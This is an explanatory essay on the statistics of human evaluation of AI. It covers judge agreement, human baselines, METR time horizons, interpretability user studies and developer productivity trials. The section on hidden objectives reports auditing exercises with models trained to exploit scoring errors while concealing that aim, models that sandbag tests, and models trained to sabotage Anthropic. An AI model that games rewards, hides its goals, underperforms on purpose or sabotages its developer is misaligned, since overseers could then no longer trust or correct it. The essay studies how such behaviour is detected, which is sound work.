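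These numbers apply only to fairly clear preferences. If the true split is 60 to 40, about 65 votes are enough for 95% of samples to have the same majority as the true split. At 55 to 45, it takes about 270. Statistical significance is a stricter standard, and a study needs about 190 votes for an 80% chance of reaching it when the true split is 60 to 40.

Collecting more verdicts did not make up for a poor AI judge. With 25 verdicts, two of the judges reached the same conclusion as humans in 22 of the 23 pairings. The worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, did not reach the human conclusion in 16 pairings at any sample size tested, though it ran with reasoning turned off and might do better with it on. Checking one AI judge against another would not catch every error, because the two best judges made the same mistake on the remaining pairing. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find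 out which judge suits the task. They also report dropping a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons.

A small human sample can be enough to detect a judge as bad as Luna, but it is too small to estimate a good judge's agreement with people very precisely. If a judge agrees with people on 40 of 50 items, the confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 67% to 89%. For safety labels, the sample also needs enough unsafe items, because if only 3% are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe will agree with people 97% of the time.

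### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Raters can agree because they are right, or because someone taught or selected them to give the same answers. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT raters, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. High agreement in such a group shows that the raters have learned the researchers' standard, which is useful if the standard is good, but it doesn't show that other people share that standard.

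Screening may not improve the data much. The screened InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening test, agreed 77%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by flagging people who disagreed with the others unusually often. This is especially risky in a study of disagreement because it can discard sincere minority views. They reduced that risk by inspecting each person's answers before removing anyone, but this relies on their own judgment. Fast responses and repeated identical answers are safer signs of carelessness because they don't depend on what the rater thinks.

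*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against the related mistake of evaluating a model with the same raters whose labels trained it. A good score then shows that the model has learned to produce outputs those raters like, possibly by exploiting their quirks. New raters provide a better test only if they did not receive the same coaching.

Crowd workers who get their answers from a chatbot can also raise agreement. Suppose raters normally agree 72% of the time, and a third of them start copying verdicts from the same AI model, which also agrees with people 72% of the time. Both raters are copying in one pair out of nine, and those pairs always agree, so overall agreement rises to 75%. A typical copier agrees with the other raters 81% of the time, and an honest rater 72%. A researcher who removed everyone below 75% would keep the copiers and lose most of the honest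 raters.

Common quality checks are poorly suited to catching raters who copy their answers from a chatbot. Müller and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, did not notice deliberately incoherent conversations or finished unrealistically fast. A worker with a capable chatbot could pass the first two checks, and could pass the third by waiting before submitting. Copying is most damaging when the ratings are meant to validate an AI judge, because the researcher would unknowingly be comparing one AI system with another. One safeguard is to have a few people rate the same items under supervision. If the AI judge agrees with the online raters much more than with the supervised ones, the online ratings are suspect.

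### The case against learning from observed preferences

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to training models on observed human behavior, however carefully researchers collect the data. They point out that a larger sample reduces only sampling error. It does not help if the raters come from the wrong population, if certain kinds of people decline to take part, or if raters tend to favor the first option they see. People's choices can also be inconsistent. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A while agreeing that this makes no sense. And preferences can shift as people use AI systems, so a model trained on last year's ratings may itself have changed what people want.

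Rodemann and colleagues would prefer to train models on explicit principles, which outsiders can read and criticize, and to correct a model's behavior after training where possible. They support this with an experiment comparing two methods of generating text. One scored better on a measure based on stated criteria, such as coherence, and the other scored better on similarity to human writing. Human evaluators found the first method's text more coherent 66% of the time. But the experiment relies on observed human preferences to decide which method is better, so it also shows why developers still need data on those preferences.

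Rodemann and colleagues give a reply to their own argument. Training on ratings can cheaply improve performance when a developer wants to serve a particular group in a particular application, and InstructGPT's developers claimed no more than that. The argument is much stronger against a developer who presents the preferences of 40 contractors as human values in general.

Written principles don't prevent disagreement between people, because someone has to interpret them. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on offensive language that doesn't specify whether a model may quote such language in a lesson. A developer can settle that case by rewriting the rule, but will usually discover the ambiguity only by asking several people to apply the rule and seeing them disagree.

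## Checking a human baseline before comparing a model with people

A claim that a model is "better than humans" compares two measurements, and researchers usually take the model's measurement much more carefully. The claim needs to name the human population, since software engineers and online volunteers will score differently on the same test. The people and the model have to answer the same items with comparable time, tools and incentives, and both scores need a margin of error.

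Testing conditions alone can determine whether people or models score higher. *HumanVQA* tested 20 models on 960 questions about pictures, and tested people on the same questions under several viewing conditions. People averaged 67% when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 13 of the models scored higher. They averaged 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, and only six models scored higher. Most of the study offered two options per question, and restoring the original two to five options on a subset of the items also lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

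Few benchmark papers give readers enough detail to check any of this. In the *HumanVQA* audit of 101 reports, 28% gave a human score without saying how many people produced it, and only one stated a time limit. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist for designing, running and reporting them. They concluded that most of the comparisons aren't very trustworthy, and that many studies tested too few people or gave people and models tasks that differed in practice.

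For chemistry and biology evaluations, *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should report:

- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- what resources they could use
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's
- if there was no human baseline, why not, and what the developer used instead

The list is short enough to apply to any benchmark, and several famous human scores would fail it.

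### MMLU, MATH and GPQA

The 90% usually quoted for experts on MMLU is an estimate. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), who introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, tested workers from an online marketplace, who scored 34.5%, but did not test any experts. They estimated an expert score of 89.8% by using the 95th percentile score of test-takers where the questions came from a real exam, and making an educated guess for the other subjects.

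In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on the test. Its 0.2-point lead is smaller than the standard error of its score, which is about 0.25 points on 14,000 questions. The human figure of 89.8% is an educated guess, so it has no standard error. Google also obtained the 90.0% by sampling 32 answers to each question. With the usual prompt, the model scored 83.7%.

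Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) tested only six people on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. All were university students, and each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that score of 90% became the usual human baseline. In 2024, when the best model scored about 84%, Stanford's AI Index reported that AI still trailed humans at competition mathematics. That model would have beaten four of the six students. The medalist's ability is also uncertain, because 18 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run score anywhere from 68% to 99%.

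GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions by Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), has a better baseline because it reports separate scores for two groups, so a reader can tell which group a model has passed. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

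In 2024, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had surpassed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The model scored about 77%, and experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70%. GPQA's original experts had scored about 81% on the same subset, which is higher than o1's score. But questions were included in the subset partly because the original experts had answered them correctly, which inflates the 81% figure. OpenAI's new experts were therefore the fairer comparison. OpenAI added that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect.

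### What nine people can show

Suppose nine professionals take a 200-question test and average 84%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them. The standard error of their average is 10/√9, or 3.3 points. With only nine people, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors to either side, or from about 76% to 92%.

The model's score is uncertain too. At 88% on 200 questions, its standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/200), or 2.3 points. The standard error of the gap between the model and the human baseline is therefore √(3.3² + 2.3²), or 4.0 points. The table repeats the calculation for other scores, allowing for the small number of people.

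| Model score | Gap from the human average | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −14 points | −23 to −5 |
| 80% | −4 points | −13 to 5 |
| 88% | 4 points | −5 to 13 |
| 95% | 11 points | 3 to 19 |

With this baseline, a researcher can tell whether a model is better or worse than the average professional only if the model scores below about 75% or above about 92%. Comparing scores question by question would usually narrow the intervals a little, but most of the uncertainty comes from having only nine people. Distinguishing a 3-point gap from zero would take about 46 people, even if the model's score were known exactly.

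Beating the average is also a weaker claim than beating professionals in general. If a model outscores all nine, the calculation used earlier for rare failures shows that as many as 28% of professionals could still beat it. To show that fewer than one professional in 20 can beat it, the researcher would have to test 59 and find that the model beats every one. Such claims become the interesting ones once a model passes the average person, but the people needed to test them are the hardest to recruit.

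### METR's time horizons

Some evaluators measure how long people take instead of how often they are right. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. The calculation fits this curve to a model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If every time in the human baseline doubled, h would double as well, without any change in what the model can do.

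According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so an engineer who already knew the project would probably be faster.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts per METR task at only about four. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. In its release notes for that version, METR (2026) reports them for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

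Individual times also vary widely. In an analysis of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. On the same assumptions, if one person finishes a task in four hours, the 95% range for its true length is about 52 minutes to 18 hours. Four successful attempts that average four hours narrow the range to 1.9 to 8.6 hours. Expert estimates of a task's length are noisier than timed attempts.

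Failed attempts complicate the estimate further. In HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks, 61% of human attempts succeeded, and 110 of 189 tasks had at least one success, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two others give up after 8. The recorded length is √(2 × 4.5), or 3 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least 8 hours each, the geometric mean for all four would be at least 4.9 hours.

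One of the method's developers defends this choice in a post on its limitations, where METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Someone who quits out of boredom reveals little about how long the work takes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failures included and found that they rose by 28% to 47%. Other choices about the human times push in different directions:

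| Change to the human times | Effect on 50% time horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed attempts | Up 28% to 47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Correct for random error | Down about 30% for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible | METR |
| Cap every task at 8 hours | Down 10% to 15% for recent models | METR |
| Assume a shared error as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

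Random error inflates the horizons of the best models because the longest recorded task times tend to be overestimates. Dropping failures has the opposite effect. The two biases may be similar in size, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

Some critics think METR makes the wrong comparison, because people also fail long tasks and a 50% success rate doesn't represent human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes finding the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the baseliners. It reports that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. But the proposed measure depends on the human failures that METR considers uninformative. If people gave up on long tasks because they were bored, models would seem to overtake them too early.

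METR's own staff treat the exact numbers with caution. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and does not take the figure literally. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In November 2026, METR published a new version of its task set, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes work that calls for judgment. For example, METR's researchers scored evaluations that models had designed and found none of them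 useful. The longer tasks are hard enough for stronger models to fail, which was no longer true of the old set. But they also make the human baseline depend more on estimates, because timing several professionals on weeks of work would be extremely expensive.

### When a rough baseline is enough

A precise human baseline is a waste of money if the gap between the model and people is large. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, the best model scored 44%. Their guess at expert accuracy could have been 20 points too high, and experts would still have been far ahead.

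METR similarly argues that errors of a factor of two or three in individual human times have little effect on how fast horizons grow, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, however, the long tasks would look too short, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

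The argument weakens as models approach human performance, which can happen quickly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that professionals had already completed, and counted how often evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

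A second professional wouldn't score 100% either, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean the model is 41% of the way to human level. If two freelancers were equally good and every comparison had a winner, each would beat the other half the time. Ties count as successes, so the human score would be somewhat above 50%, depending on how often evaluators call a tie. A model that scores 2.5% is far below human level whether that level is 55% or 100%, but one that scores 41.3% is close to professionals in the first case and far behind them in the second. Commissioning a second freelancer for even 50 of the projects would give a rough estimate of the human score.

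Other tests of real work use a single employer's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The comparison is narrow, but the reader knows whose standard the models missed.

### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers would rather evaluate people and AI systems working together than compare them. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations," in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that benchmarks steer development, so testing AI alone encourages developers to build replacements for workers. They would also measure whether people learn from the system, know when to trust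 it and recover from its mistakes. They cite earlier work in which a more accurate model made the human-AI team less useful because people could not predict when the model would be wrong.

Cost is an obvious objection. Kulveit and colleagues would use cheap model-only tests for screening, AI imitations of people for refining designs, and real participants only for systems close to release. They concede that the imitations probably understate human bias and fatigue.

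Differences between people are a harder problem, because participants now vary in both their own skill and how well they use AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest having each person work under several conditions. That is difficult with a long task, because someone who has solved it with one model can't start fresh with another.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

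The pilot didn't need a score for people working without a model, so the question of which people a model has to beat doesn't arise. However, it can't show how much either model adds to what people could do alone. It also used only one task, and a different program might have favored the older model.

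## Judging user studies of interpretability tools

User studies of interpretability tools can test whether people are able to predict what a model will do, find its faults, or accept its answers when they are right and override them when they are wrong. Many studies only ask people whether an explanation made sense. That is easier, but people often can't tell whether an explanation has helped them.

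### Predicting a model's output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In a forward simulation test, people study examples of the model's behavior and then predict its output on other inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see one input and the model's output, then predict the model's output on an altered version of that input.

An explanation can seem to help people predict a model's output just because it gives that output away. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent this. They had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two small models, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that guessed from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions, saw explanations, and then made the same predictions again. In the forward test, the explanations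 covered different examples from those the students had to predict. The models were wrong on half of the test inputs, so students could not do well by working out the correct answer and assuming the model was right.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and reported 20 comparisons, two of which were significant. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input pushed the model toward its answer, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points (p = 0.014). A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 10 points (p = 0.032). If no explanation had any effect, one comparison in 20 would still be significant on average. The 20 comparisons also overlap, because Hase and Bansal divided the same 2,166 responses once by type of data and once by type of test.

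The other 18 results don't show that explanations are useless. The typical confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the estimate, so the study had 80% power only for gains of about 14 points or more. Some combinations of dataset and explanation had as few as three complete tests, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

There was also no group that took the test twice without explanations. Students restudied the same material before their second attempt, so practice could account for part of any gain. This weakens the two positive results, but it can't explain why most methods showed so little benefit. Null results are common in this literature. For example, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites an earlier study in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture.

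### Feeling of understanding

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did." They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and 5 points. An increase of 5 points would be useful, so ratings may carry some information, but these data do not justify using them in place of a test.

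Studies of language models have found similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

The paper's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy is stronger than the data support. A gain of 2 percentage points on 700 questions is 14 more correct predictions. If the explanations made 33 wrong predictions right and 19 right predictions wrong, the gain would not be statistically significant, even before allowing for repeated answers from the same people. The rise in confidence is much larger. An auditor who responded to explanations in the same way would become more confident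 without becoming noticeably more accurate.

Reasoning models write out steps before answering, which seems to offer a more direct view of how they work. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, to test whether readers could tell which earlier step a later one depended on. To identify these dependencies, they deleted steps one at a time and recorded whether the model then wrote something different. Eighty people each answered 50 four-option questions and averaged 29% correct, against 25% for guessing. People who expected to do well did no better than the rest.

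With 80 people, the standard error from differences between participants is only about 1 point. The 50 questions are the weaker part of the sample. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 35%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The average also combines two very different scores, 38% on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on reasoning by Qwen-3. "People cannot follow AI reasoning" is too broad a summary, because the result depended so much on the model and the questions all came from simple math problems.

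A test can also be too easy to show whether a tool helps. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave 18 computer science students a tool that displays a language model's internal workings with AI-written explanations. Comprehension scores did not correlate significantly with experience of language models (r = 0.30, p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus took as a sign that the tool had reduced barriers for novices. But the confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. Novices averaged 95% and experts 100%, so experience could make little difference to the scores. The high scores would be evidence for the tool only if similar students did worse without it.

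### Making a decision with the tool

Prediction tests force people to pay attention to an explanation, which someone making a decision can ignore. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations using pictures of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The system was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognized.

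In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the system's advice.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

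A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy and concluded that people preferred being shown similar meals. People making real decisions preferred the ingredient lists, which were worse at helping them catch the system's mistakes (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking a list of ingredients took more effort, so people trusted the system instead. The reversal is more credible because they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

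The evidence that explanations help at all is weaker. People who saw the system's advice with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the advice (p = 0.02). That test appears to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If answers from the same person had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12. The group with explanations also did no better than the system would have done alone.

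Whether simulatability (how well users can predict a model's output) is a good test depends on the user's job. A doctor needs to make the right diagnosis, and predicting the software's output is only a stand-in for that. An auditor deciding whether to clear a model for release needs to predict how it will behave, so simulation tests are closer to the real task. However, an auditor with a deadline may read explanations less carefully than a study participant with no other work to do.

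### How many papers test their claims on people

The survey behind the 0.7% figure, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, probably understates how often researchers test explanations on people. It searched 18,254 papers for phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and found 128 that had tested an explanation method on people. This search would miss a paper that describes its user study only in the main text. The survey also cites an earlier review, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated their methods with users.

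The quality of the tests is as much of a problem as their number. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Participants' ties to the researchers matter too. In a simulation test for *InterroLang* (2023), a system that explains language models through dialogue, four of the six participants had co-written the paper. They could check that the test worked, but they already knew what the explanations were supposed to convey.

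### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditing exercise tests whether people can find a model's flaws. One group trains a flaw into a model, and other teams investigate it without knowing what the flaw is. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model's objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and it had learned to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

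Three successes among four teams are good evidence that auditors can discover a concealed objective, because one success is enough to establish that. But four teams are too few to estimate well how often auditors would succeed. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%. Each team counts as one participant, whatever its size, because its members shared their findings.

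The exercise also cannot determine which tool helped the teams succeed. The teams differed in skill and in their access to the model, so a successful team may have had better tools, more skilled members or both. Suppose all three successful teams had used a tool that the fourth lacked. If the tool made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that the team without it was the one that failed. No other pattern of tool use could provide stronger statistical evidence from three successes and one failure.

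Auditors' success also depends on the flaw they are looking for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but access to the models' outputs alone was not enough.

An exercise needs normal models as well as altered ones, because an auditor who suspects every model will never miss a flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included both. One person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two normal ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior, so they were easier to catch than models with a concealed objective. With no misses in three saboteurs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on this auditor's miss rate is 63%, and the study doesn't measure how other auditors would do.

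### Replacing human teams with AI auditors

People can take part in an auditing exercise only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Its researchers therefore gave the exercise from Marks and colleagues to an AI agent, which they could restart repeatedly. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

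Four human teams are enough to show that the teams were almost certainly better than a single run of the agent, which succeeded 13% of the time. If each team had the same 13% chance, three or more of the four would succeed less than 1% of the time. The teams may not have been better than the pooled agents, which succeeded 42% of the time, because teams with a 42% chance would produce the same result about one time in five. Anthropic had also used the exercise while developing the agent, which probably makes both of the agent's success rates too high.

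Sheshadri and colleagues used AI auditors to compare tools. They trained 14 hidden behaviors into 56 models, and the same agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for about 11,600 audits in total. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and raised the rate to 58%. A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22%, partly because the target then reported faults it didn't have.

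This design can estimate a success rate and attribute it to a tool, which the human exercise could not do. But Claude Haiku 4.5 ran every audit, so in one sense the study has a single participant. More runs would measure that model's performance more precisely, but they wouldn't show how a person would use the tools. The model often used them badly. For example, it never tried a basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. A human expert might get more out of the same tool, or be misled by a different one.

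AI stand-ins also differ from people in simulation tests. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved AI judges' accuracy by about 15 to 30 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. An AI judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that an AI simulator can bypass the explanation. If it can already predict how a similar model would answer, a correct prediction does not show that the explanation was informative.

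It is unclear whether a tool that helps human or AI auditors find deliberately implanted flaws would help them find ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an AI predictor, notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the flaw into the model.

### Watching five people use a tool

A developer who wants to improve a tool may learn more from watching five people use it than from measuring the average performance of 50. If a confusing display misleads one user in three, there is an 87% chance that it will mislead at least one of the five, and the developer can see what went wrong. The developer couldn't tell from an average accuracy score that users misread a color scale or never opened the most useful panel.

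Comments and written reasons can also explain a disappointing average. In Hong and Roth's study, the average gain was only 2 points. Volunteers wrote down how they made each prediction, and some had started with the right answer, then changed it because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on what the model did next. This points to a specific fault in the explanations that couldn't be identified from the average alone.

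The same method can trace a success to a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and found little benefit on average. But on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the autoencoders raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The researchers picked this case out of hundreds of combinations, so the numbers alone are weak evidence. The record of what happened is more convincing, because the tool displayed features related to regulation and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

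Buçinca and colleagues watched 11 people decide about meals while thinking aloud. One said of the ingredient lists that "you can see what it's detecting but not why," a comment a designer could act on immediately. But eight of the 11 preferred the similar meals, the opposite of the majority preference in the larger decision experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. The 11 were also mostly graduate students rather than online workers, which could account for some of the difference.

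Asking users to think aloud is a poor way to learn which tool they prefer or how carefully they would normally use it. A few trouble-free sessions also can't show that a tool is safe to rely on, because even if all five users read a display correctly, the true rate of misreading could be as high as 45%. A developer who finds a fault in these sessions can fix it and watch five new people, then save the larger comparison for a version without obvious problems.

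## Reading trials of people working with AI

Once a tool has no obvious faults, researchers can run a randomized trial to measure how much it changes people's work. They randomize either which people work with the AI or which tasks each person does with it. The choice between randomizing people and randomizing tasks affects how many participants the trial needs and whom the result describes.

### Randomizing people or tasks

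Researchers can randomize people, so that each participant works under one condition throughout, or randomize tasks, so that every participant works under both. Randomizing tasks gives more statistical power because differences in people's general speed cancel out.

Suppose n people each do m tasks, with half of all the tasks in each condition. The variance of the estimated effect is:

- randomizing people: (4P + 2D + 4E/m) / n
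- randomizing tasks: (D + 4E/m) / n

P is the variance in people's general speed, D is the variance in how much AI helps each person, and E is the remaining variance between one person's tasks. Randomizing tasks removes P, which is often large. D remains in both formulas, so a trial with few people gives an uncertain estimate however many tasks they do.

Trials of novices usually have to randomize people, because what someone learns from AI on one task carries over to the next.

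Both designs also depend on what participants will agree to. Randomizing people requires volunteers who would accept having no AI for the whole study. Randomizing tasks requires them to give up AI for about half their work. If they choose their own tasks, they can hold back the ones they would hate to do without AI, and the result then applies only to the tasks they were willing to submit.

### METR's early-2025 trial

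*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* is the best-known trial that randomized tasks. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

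In the METR trial, which covered 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when AI was available, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The trial provides stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. The interval for the slowdown only just excludes zero, but even a 2% slowdown would be 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed. Their forecasts of task times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not bad at estimating in general.

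METR also used those forecasts to adjust the result. The raw times were 34% longer with AI, partly because the tasks in that condition happened to be slightly harder.

The published interval gives a rough estimate of how much precision METR gained by randomizing tasks rather than developers. It implies that actual times typically differed from the model's predictions by a factor of about 1.9. Suppose the developers' general speeds also typically differed by a factor of 1.5. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, the interval around the same 19% slowdown would have run from about −25% to 89%. Matching the actual trial's precision would have taken about 120 developers.

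Sixteen people is still a small sample of developers. If AI's effect varied between them with a standard deviation of about 20%, and the published interval doesn't account for this, the correct interval would be about −1% to 43%. The evidence of a slowdown would then be fairly convincing for these 16 people but less so for experienced developers in general.

Domenic, who took part in the trial, maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. One task that Domenic expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours with AI. The AI repeatedly failed to follow the project's style and got stuck on simple problems. But directing the AI turned repetitive work into a game, which was more fun and may be why the work felt faster than it was.

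Domenic completed 19 tasks, nine with AI and ten without. With so few tasks, a comparison has 80% power only if AI more than doubles a person's working time or more than halves it. Domenic's account helps explain how AI could waste time, but the task times could not show whether it did so on average.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

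| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented the 18% as a proven gain. Neither group in the second trial had a significant speed-up. The two groups combined took 6% less time, with an interval from 16% less to 5% more.

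There is somewhat better evidence that AI's effect improved between the trials. Tasks went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time, a relative improvement of about 31%, with an interval from roughly 5% to 50%. But this compares all 16 original developers with the ten who returned, and those ten may have been the ones who already did better with AI.

METR considers the new data unreliable because some developers and tasks are missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably also made people less willing to do tedious work.

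Suppose the trial is missing 30% of the relevant tasks, and AI would have halved the time for each of them. The average reduction would then be about 22%, not 6%. With ten times as many developers and tasks, recruited in the same way, the interval around the 6% would narrow to a reduction of about 3% to 9%, which would still exclude the correct figure of 22%.

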